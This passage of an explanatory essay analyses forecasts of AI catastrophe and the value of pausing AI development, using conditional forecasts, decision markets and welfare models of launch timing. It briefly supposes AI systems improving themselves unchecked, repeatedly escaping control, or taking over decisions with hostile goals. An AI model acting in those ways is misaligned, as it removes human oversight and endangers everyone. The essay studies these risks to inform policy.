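| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | 15% by 2026 |
| Chip firmware that tracks how people use the chips | 7% by 2028 |
| API restrictions | 7% by 2027 |
| API restrictions and model export controls | 5% by 2027 |

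An API lets other programs send requests to an AI model. That spring, programs such as Auto-GPT had begun to wrap chatbots in software that let them work through tasks on their own. The participants worried that such a system might keep making itself more capable by rewriting its wrapper. API restrictions would stop a model from sending requests to itself, and export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the US to release the most powerful models openly.

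The median probability of this kind of self-improvement was 90% without API restrictions, 67% with them, and 60% with both policies. Aldred concludes that making API restrictions more likely could be valuable to anyone worried about self-improvement.

However, the 23-point drop may be mostly due to something other than API restrictions. If API restrictions have a 7% chance and both policies together have a 5% chance, then five out of every seven futures with API restrictions also have export controls. Self-improvement has a 60% chance in those five and an average chance of 67% across all seven, so its chance in the other two must be about 84.5%. On these figures, API restrictions alone are associated with a drop of only 5.5 points. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from a handful of people, but a campaigner who won only API restrictions might reduce the chance of self-improvement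 by much less than 23 points.

The workshop's participants gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, but they didn't estimate this chance with and without each policy. Making self-improvement less likely might reduce the risk of catastrophe a great deal or hardly at all. Participants also thought limits on computing power would raise the chance of having more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the top companies could no longer pull ahead. More competitors could intensify the race, although the group that discussed this thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh that risk.

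### Why a pause can look dangerous

The workshop's participants also forecast policies conditional on events. They put the chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and 10% otherwise. A disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it led a head of state or senior minister from one of five major powers to express concern publicly. The participants expected such an event to win support for policies that had seemed too extreme.

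Some campaigners plan on the same basis. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends pressing AI companies and the state of California for a pause or a sharp slowdown, but lobbying the federal government for one only if a major incident happens first.

If pauses tend to follow alarming events, then a pause is evidence that something alarming has happened. A forecast of the risk if a pause happens takes that evidence into account. A government deciding whether to impose a pause needs to leave it out, because its decision won't cause the alarming events that pauses tend to follow.

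An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the world turns out to be either alarming, with AI systems repeatedly escaping control, or calm. "Risk" here means the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100.

| | Alarming world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the world is like this | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 5% |
| Risk with a pause | 20% | 2% |
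| Risk without a pause | 30% | 4% |

The pause reduces risk in both alarming and calm futures. Of 1,000 possible futures, 200 are alarming and 800 are calm. Governments pause in 120 of the alarming futures, and 24 of those end in catastrophe. They pause in 40 of the calm futures, with 0.8 expected catastrophes. The risk given a pause is therefore 24.8 out of 160, or 15.5%. The 840 futures without a pause have 54.4 expected catastrophes, a risk of 6.5%.

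If governments paused in every future, the risk would be 5.6% (20% of 20% plus 80% of 2%), and if they never paused it would be 9.2%, so pausing lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points. But a minister who saw only the two conditional forecasts would think that pausing adds 9 points and more than doubles the risk. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The bias can also make a pause look more effective than it is. The US and China are more likely to agree on a pause if they already trust each other, and that trust would make a war between them less likely with or without a pause. Forecasters who expect most pauses to come about this way would give a low risk for worlds with a pause, but the risk would be low partly because of the trust.

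### Asking about the pause itself

The simplest remedy is to ask about the intervention directly. Forecasters could suppose that on a certain date the leading countries stop training more capable models, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI looks. In the example, consistent forecasters would answer 5.6% with the pause and 9.2% without it. But a government that imposed a pause without public alarm might struggle to enforce it, so forecasters also need to know whether to assume that companies comply.

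A less artificial question describes the situation when the government decides. If the forecasters know everything the government knows, they learn nothing new from its choice. They would compare 20% with 30% in the alarming world and 2% with 4% in the calm one.

Economists have worked on this problem mainly through decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. People bet on what will happen under each option, and the organisers cancel the bets on options that are not chosen. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of a Tesla board considering firing Elon Musk. The board could run one market on the share price if it fires him and another if he stays, then compare the prices.

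Dynomight doubts that such prices show what a decision would cause, and explains why with a thought experiment. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. A day before trading ends, the organisers reveal which kind of coin B is. They then flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other one.

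Before the reveal, coin A is slightly better, but a trader who buys a contract on coin B can hardly lose. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organisers flip it and the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, the organisers flip A and refund the trader. Traders should therefore pay nearly $1 for a contract that would be worth 59 cents if the organisers were certain to flip B. When someone ran the experiment, real traders did bid B far above A, so anyone who chose a coin from those early prices would have picked the worse one.

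Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but thinks organisers can avoid the problem. The bias appears only when new information comes out after people set prices and someone then uses it to decide. In the experiment, prices were no longer misleading by the time the market closed. Hanson advises announcing the moment of decision shortly beforehand and letting people who know what the decision-maker knows trade. If the timing is uncertain, "wait" should be a separate option, with a fresh decision at each date. A forecast made today about a pause at some unspecified time before 2030 falls far short of these conditions, because governments may learn a great deal about AI before they decide.

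The most reliable remedy is to choose the policy at random. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, imagines a decision-maker who rolls two dice and, if both show a one, decides the policy by coin toss. Forecasts conditional on a double one then show the policy's effect, because a pause chosen by coin toss is no more likely in an alarming world than in a calm one. Hanson also suggests a less demanding version, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates for adopting one could still be biased. A reader of the post added that even the estimates without a change are good only if the forecasts are conditional on a random rejection.

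Governments are unlikely to decide at random whether to halt AI research worldwide. Randomising is more realistic for smaller measures, such as the order in which companies must undergo a new safety audit.

### Why nobody can score the option not taken

As with the expert panel's scenarios, nobody can check a forecast for an option that governments don't take. If API restrictions never become law, for example, there will be no outcome to compare with the workshop's 67%.

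Paying forecasters for accuracy can give them a reason to lie when their forecasts determine a decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can improve only the forecast for A. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert raises A's figure to 70% and falsely lowers B's below that, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert earns a reward for correcting A's figure.

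Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can fully remove this incentive unless the decision-maker has some chance of choosing every option, however bad it looks. If every option does have a chance, they show how to pay people so that honesty is the best policy:

Reward = ordinary accuracy score ÷ probability of choosing that option

Suppose a government will follow the market's advice with 95% probability and do the opposite with 5% probability. It multiplies experts' scores by 20 if it takes the unlikely option and by about 1.05 if it takes the likely one. The larger multiplier offsets the smaller chance of being scored, so an expert's expected reward for a good forecast is the same for both options and the expert gains nothing by steering the decision.

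To keep forecasters honest, the government has to go against the best available advice one time in twenty. If it cuts that to one time in a thousand, it must multiply some scores by a thousand, and as the chance approaches zero, its worst possible loss grows without limit. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to create the same incentives with tradable contracts. If an option has a 5% chance of being chosen, a winning contract on it pays $20 instead of $1.

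The proof also assumes that experts care only about their expected payment, consider each forecast separately and have no stake in the decision. The last assumption is especially doubtful for AI, since many of the people who know most about it work for companies that a pause would hurt.

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), the same team considers paying a single expert to recommend an option. Many kinds of decision-maker, including one who wants the best average result, can reward honesty this way without choosing an option at random. A government could therefore learn that an expert thinks a pause is the better option, but not necessarily how much the pause would change the risk.

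Surveys that don't pay for accuracy remove these temptations, but they also give people no financial reason to think carefully. Respondents who want a pause can still exaggerate the danger of continuing without one, and nobody will be able to prove them wrong once the pause begins.

### Pauses that outlast the forecast

A pause can also seem more effective than it is when the forecast ends too early. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2035 without a pause and in 2055 with a twenty-year pause, and that it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first fifteen years and none afterward. Researchers might use the extra twenty years to make AGI safer, or they might achieve nothing.

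| Invented AI-caused risk | By 2050 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 10% |
| Pause that only delays AGI | 0% | 10% |
| Pause that also makes AGI safer | 0% | 6% |

With a horizon of 2050, both pauses seem to remove the whole risk, but with a horizon of 2070, one removes four percentage points and the other removes none. A forecast for 2050 can't distinguish a catastrophe that a pause prevents from one that it postpones. Postponement still has value, since people who would have died in the 2040s live about twenty years longer. A later horizon would show the difference, but people find the 2060s harder to forecast than the 2040s.

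In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She offers this as a reason not to fear stopping. If she is right, a forecast of what a pause achieves should cover the years after it ends.

A question about a pause also has to specify how long it lasts and who takes part. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement would probably be needed too. He reads Dario Amodei as believing that the US could make the risk very small mostly by slowing down unilaterally. Neither view comes with a percentage, but a survey that asked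 about "a pause" without saying who would take part would mix forecasts for a US pause with forecasts for an international one.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Human panels take weeks to answer a set of questions, so asking them about dozens of policies is impractical. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts from AI models. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, with at most one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a probability with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook*, 2026).

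The headline forecasts are medians of the four models' answers. A catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Forecast on 10 September 2026 | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

For 2050, these are two to three times the expert panel's medians of 2% for AI and 4.2% for all causes. As in the 2022 tournament, subtracting the AI figure from the all-cause figure doesn't give the risk in a world without AI.

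With only four models, one unusual answer can shift the median a lot. The forecasts for AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so if the median is 6% and no forecast exceeds 7.5%, three of the models must have given at least 4.5%. If a new model replaced GPT-6 Astra and agreed with Opus 5, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%, although the world would be no safer. Anyone following the dashboard over time needs to check whether the median moved because models revised their forecasts or because the set of models changed.

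Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked independently. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models without web access the 2023 survey's general question about AI advances. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys, and 18% of their written explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Estimates rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, but it is unclear whether this reflects a better understanding of the danger or just different training text.

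The models on the institute's dashboard can also look up published forecasts, including those of the institute's own expert panel, so similar answers from the panel and the dashboard wouldn't count as two separate findings.

### What the factor of 1.42 measures

The dashboard also shows how the forecasts change if AI improves faster than expected. Each model first predicts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch index six months later. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumes that the score will be at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, and forecasts the risk again. The probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

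This comparison is with the models' ordinary forecast, which already allows for fast progress, rather than with a world of slow progress. That partly explains why 1.42 is so much smaller than the panel's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress by 2100. The panel also compared very different levels of AI in 2030, while the dashboard's question is about a moderately surprising score after six months.

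The factor also doesn't measure how much risk a government would remove by holding the score down. A high score in March 2027 would be a sign of other things, such as heavier spending, fiercer competition or AI systems that do more of the research. Suppose the risk by 2030 is 0.8% if AI companies are in a reckless race and 0.14% if they aren't, and the two cases are equally likely. The overall risk is then 0.47%. If a high score is four times as likely in a race as without one, seeing one raises the chance of a race to 80% and the risk to 0.67%. This gives the same factor of 1.42, but the score itself doesn't affect the risk in this example, so a law that capped scores and left the race as reckless as before wouldn't reduce the risk.

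The true effect could also be larger than the factor. Faster progress might prompt governments to act, and their response would offset some of the danger that the progress itself creates.

The institute's launch white paper includes preliminary model forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. These are closer to what a government needs, provided that they are conditional on someone imposing the policy. If they are conditional only on the policy existing, the policy can count as evidence of trouble, as it can in human forecasts.

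### Can AI make conditional forecasts?

In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that the institute had tried conditional questions about a year earlier. The AI systems of the time did significantly worse on these and seemed not to fully understand them. The experts Alexander spoke to in November expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They are working on a better test.

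Even a perfect conditional forecast wouldn't answer the causal question alone, but Alexander describes a way to build an answer from many of them. In the invented pause example, a model could forecast the risk with and without a pause in both the alarming world and the calm one, then weight the results by 20% and 80%. That gives the correct risks of 5.6% with a pause and 9.2% without. A real forecast would have to account for more than one difference between possible worlds. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether there has been a serious incident and whether the US and China are cooperating, make 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but an AI system could do so with more computation.

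The method depends on which facts the forecaster holds fixed. If they leave out something that makes both a pause and a catastrophe more likely, the bias remains. Holding too many facts fixed can also distort the comparison. For example, if the forecaster holds AI's abilities in 2030 fixed when comparing a world that pauses in 2027 with one that doesn't, the comparison excludes much of what the pause was supposed to change.

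The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether AI systems can make causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can observe what happens under both options and score forecasts for each. Alexander thinks this can show how much accuracy drops from ordinary to conditional to causal questions. It can at least expose systems that confuse conditional questions with causal ones. Good results would be less reassuring about forecasts of AI catastrophe, because a game has fixed rules and a forecaster can learn from thousands of finished games.

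Forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Forecasting catastrophe under faster AI progress requires skill at both conditional questions and questions about AI, so parity on ordinary questions is only limited support for such a forecast.

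In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes giving conditional forecasts legal force. A regulator would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if development continued as planned. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause, and work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a set period.

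Abaluck gives an unusually complete example of a conditional question. It asks for the chance that a biological incident kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without extra biological safeguards. The incident counts only if access to the model was necessary for it or contributed substantially to it. Abaluck is much less definite about the level of risk that should trigger action. Abaluck thinks a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly justify immediate action but leaves lower thresholds for further study.

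The proposal dates from June 2026, when Abaluck still judged the best human forecasters more accurate than AI. It requires AI forecasters to demonstrate their accuracy before anyone relies on them, which they could do on frequent events such as model release dates and test scores. Their disaster forecasts would remain hard to check, because each pause the regulator ordered would prevent the conditions that the forecast had assumed.

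Abaluck also concedes that a regulator would ideally know how each possible response changes the risk. A 10% chance of disaster if a company continues is a strong reason to act, but it doesn't show whether a six-month pause would reduce the risk to 1% or to 9%, or whether a rival with weaker safeguards would take the lead in the meantime.

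## Comparing AI risk with a world without superintelligence

Few of the forecasts so far describe the world without superintelligence that would follow a decision to stop. Several philosophers and economists have built models that put numbers on that world. In one model, launching superintelligence is worthwhile at any risk below 97%, and in another only at a risk below 0.28%. These thresholds differ so much mostly because the models count different things as losses and include different dangers in the world without superintelligence.

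### Years of life for people now alive

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

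If *x* is the probability of failure, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 years whenever:

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

The threshold depends on how long and how good life is after a successful launch. If life expectancy after the launch is only 60 years, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If each of those 60 years is twice as good as a year now, they count as 120, and the threshold is 66.7%.

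The threshold also depends on how much people care about distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the threshold drops from 97% to about 44%.

The 97% is a limit on the risk to people's own remaining years, so it doesn't show whether superintelligence makes human extinction more or less likely. Everyone now alive also dies in Bostrom's comparison world, only later, so each person loses an average of 40 years if a launch fails. The calculation gives no weight to people who would never be born, because Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations for later work.

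A government could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime, at a rate of 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left on average. Bostrom calculates the wait that gives people now alive the most years, without discounting:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
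| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and often when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. (One entry in Bostrom's full table is wrong. As a reader pointed out, the best wait for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year is 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

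Another reader asked whether the launch would ever happen, since the people alive each year could decide again to wait. In this model it does happen, because people wait only until the risk falls to a fixed level. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 18.6%, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to it.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once AGI exists and researchers can test the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. Someone who faced a 20% risk at the start would do best to wait 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, though he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm.

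### Objections to the 97% threshold

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation ignores what people want. Many people care about future generations, and he suspects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also says that Bostrom can't escape responsibility for a reckless conclusion by calling it merely what one moral view implies.

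Bostrom replies to similar complaints that he doesn't endorse this moral view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He also points out that concern for others can favor either a later or an earlier launch. Grandparents may want a later one for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This addresses the complaint about families but not the one about people who don't exist yet.

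Even a modest concern for future generations makes the preferred wait much longer. One of Bostrom's readers recalculated the waits for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for that concern. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to launch after eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%.

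The same reader challenged the 97% figure with a thought experiment in which someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. The average number of years is the same as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, so the two score equally in Bostrom's simplest model. Most people would find the killing monstrous. For anyone who cares about the future, the launch is even worse, because the killing would leave about 240 million survivors who could rebuild.

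Bostrom answered that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models allow for people who value their first extra decades of life more than later ones. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

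Other readers questioned the two worlds. One asked why the model assumes that everyone would get the longer life. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would fall to 77%. Another pointed out that superintelligence could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. The model leaves out this outcome, and including it would lower the threshold further.

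The objection most relevant to the comparison world is that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates how this would change the best pause but never estimates how likely it is. In the scenario above, with a 50% starting risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If ordinary mortality fell to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI became possible, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years for people who discount the future less.

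The simple threshold also depends on the chance that medicine greatly extends lives without superintelligence. If there is a 10% chance that it gives people alive today 1,400 years of life, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 176 years instead of 40, and the threshold falls from 97% to 87%. With a 50% chance, the threshold falls to 49%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, but said such progress has so far been slow.

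### A one-off risk against a yearly risk

Ordinary deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, so someone who cares only about that survival needs a different model. Bostrom cites one by Binder (2021), which compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the background risk that accumulates while the launch is delayed. In this model, a successful launch permanently removes the background risk, and a failed one causes extinction.

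Let *h* be the yearly background risk of extinction, *p* the risk from launching now, and *s* the rate at which safety work reduces *p*. The chance of surviving a wait of *t* years and then a launch is:

Chance of survival = e^(−ht) × (1 − p at time t)

Waiting a little longer has a benefit and a cost. The AI risk falls at a rate of s × p. But there is also a chance, *h*, that something else destroys humanity first, and that disaster would throw away a launch with a 1 − p chance of success. Waiting is worthwhile as long as s × p is larger than h × (1 − p). The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, which gives the rule:

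s × p/(1 − p) = h

Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the rule puts the best moment at 30 years, when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best moment comes after only eight years, when the AI risk is still about 9%. The table shows the effect of assuming the wrong background risk.

| Humanity's chance of survival | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 1% a year |
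|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Wait 8 years | 90.3% | 84.0% |
| Wait 30 years | 96.1% | 73.3% |

Waiting 30 years is the best of these choices in one world and the worst in the other, although AI is equally dangerous in both.

If the background risk is 2.5% a year or more, launching immediately is best in this example. Bostrom's calculation uses 2.5% as the yearly death rate, which explains why it justifies waiting only about eight months with the same 20% risk, falling by 10% a year. His model treats ordinary deaths as the danger of waiting, whereas this example counts only extinction, so people who agree on every forecast could still want launch dates thirty years apart.

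A government under threat might also use a higher figure for background risk than humanity should. In the example above, a government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by a rival would want to launch after eight years, even if the background risk to humanity as a whole was only 0.1% a year and the best wait for humanity was 30 years.

The rate of safety progress is just as uncertain. If the AI risk fell by only 1% a year, the best wait would be 79 years with a background risk of 0.1% and zero years with a background risk of 1%.

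### Estimates of the background risk

Toby Ord is one of the few people to have estimated both AI risk and total risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports his estimates as about one in six for all causes, including about 10 percentage points from AI. The paper describes these figures as probabilities of extinction by 2100, but Ord's AI estimate was for existential catastrophe over about a century from 2020.

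Since both numbers come from one person, subtraction is reasonable. It leaves about 6.7% for other causes, or 0.07% a year if the risk is constant over a century. In the example above, with a 20% AI risk that falls by 10% a year, this rate implies a wait of about 34 years.

Ord's 10% would be the wrong starting value for *p*, however, because it already accounts for the safety work he expects humanity to do. Reducing it further for each year of waiting would count much of that work twice.

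Other estimates of the background risk vary far more. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 Metaculus users gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids carry a risk below one in 870,000 a year. They also use a widely quoted figure of 0.1% a year from the economist Nicholas Stern.

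| Estimate | Yearly background risk | Best wait in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only | below 0.0001% | at least 98 years |
| Metaculus users, non-AI share | about 0.03% | 43 years |
| Ord, non-AI share | about 0.07% | 34 years |
| Stern | 0.1% | 30 years |

The best wait changes much less than the background risk does. In this example, each tenfold fall in the background risk lengthens the best wait by about 23 years. A rough estimate of the risk is therefore still useful, but a tenfold error in either direction moves the launch date by about two decades.

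None of these figures is for a world that deliberately waits. Like the 2022 tournament's forecasts, the Metaculus and Ord figures may already include some protection from advanced AI, so the background risk without it could be higher. The years of waiting could also be unusually dangerous, since AI just short of AGI might help people make bioweapons or start a war. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. If those dangers pushed the background risk to 1% a year, the best length of wait would be eight years.

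A survey could ask directly for the missing number, the chance of extinction by a given date if no one launches superintelligence before then.

### When speed makes the world safer

The models so far treat the background risk as constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead let it depend on how advanced technology is. They argue that faster progress can then reduce total risk even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

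Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.2% risk of extinction each year before better defences make it safe. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 4.9%. If progress stops partway through, the 0.2% annual risk continues forever and extinction is eventually certain.

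The argument depends on technology eventually reaching a safe level. If no level is ever safe enough, catastrophe is inevitable however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason for hope, because richer societies spend more on safety. As people's incomes rise, further consumption matters less to them, while the future they could lose becomes more valuable. The yearly risk can then rise at first and later fall.

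Faster technological progress improves the odds of survival only slightly in their own simulation. If the risk today is about 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap that brought technology forward by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how the argument can fail. It assumes that every technology speeds up together, including the protective ones. In one of their examples, dangerous technology can accelerate while safety tools improve on a fixed schedule. The yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time:

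Yearly risk = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

Here *k* measures how fast the dangerous technology grows. With *k* at 0.5, humanity has about a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. Raising *k* to 0.8 cuts the chance to 0.7%, and the chance is zero when *k* is above 1.

The argument can also fail if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, inventing faster only makes the same risks come sooner, while stopping would avoid the later ones.

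The launch of superintelligence looks more like this second kind of danger. A company that builds it five years sooner launches with five fewer years of safety work, unless that work speeds up too. In the earlier example, it would launch at a risk of 20% instead of about 12%. Launching sooner doesn't reduce the time spent exposed to a steady hazard from superintelligence. Speed could still be worthwhile if the background risk was high enough, but showing that requires an estimate of the background risk, not just a general argument that progress brings safety.

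### Faster science and engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) applies actual forecasts to a similar choice. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it could also let terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy excludes the danger from AI, partly because most AI progress happens in companies outside the academic system he studies.

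He takes his forecasts from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and experts also estimated the chance of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered pathogen | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
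| Other pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Other pathogen | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate how much the yearly danger would rise once such viruses became feasible. If there were no risk to civilisation as a whole, science would still be worth accelerating as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15% of the population a year, or about 12 million people. Both groups' forecasts imply far fewer deaths, so in that case acceleration would be worthwhile whichever group is right.

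The choice between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts matters a great deal once extinction is included. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that science isn't worth accelerating if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. The future would have to be worth far more than that for the same conclusion to hold on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

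The same reasoning applies to the value of a one-year pause in science. Suppose that humanity loses a year of scientific benefits but avoids one year of the extra extinction risk. The gain is that risk multiplied by the value of the future. If the risk is 140 times lower, the future must be worth 140 times as much for the pause to break even, so a break-even point of 100 years of present welfare would become 14,000 years.

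A pause spares humanity that year only if it doesn't also delay the end of the danger. In one scenario Clancy describes, AI companies could carry on while academic biology slows down, and their systems might eventually provide a defence against engineered viruses. Each year the pause delayed the viruses would then shorten the unprotected period by a year. If the defence depended on the same science, a pause would delay it too, and the dangerous period would start and end later without getting shorter. Clancy also considers that it may already be too late to prevent the danger, in which case a pause would give up the benefits of science without avoiding the risk.

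### How much risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner ask how much AI risk a government acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth. Their model concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They break the risk into four probabilities:

- *p₁*, that transformative AI arrives
- *p₂*, that it takes over the important decisions if it arrives
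- *p₃*, that its goals conflict with human flourishing if it takes over
- *p₄*, that its goals go wrong later and can't be corrected, if they are good at first

Disaster can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong, so:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities. They therefore chose values that reproduce well-known P(doom) figures, and they warn against attributing the values to the people who gave those figures. Setting all four to 50% gives a P(doom) of 19%, and setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%. But if transformative AI were certain to arrive, the first set would imply a risk of 37.5%, while the second would still imply 20%.

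Growiec and Prettner then calculate the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction. Their comparison world has no existential risk and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, while with successful transformative AI it might grow by 30% a year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to welfare, and the future is discounted by 3% a year, the planner would accept a 45% risk. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, so that welfare approaches a ceiling, the limit is only 0.28%. (Their text gives this as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028.) They think the ceiling is more realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

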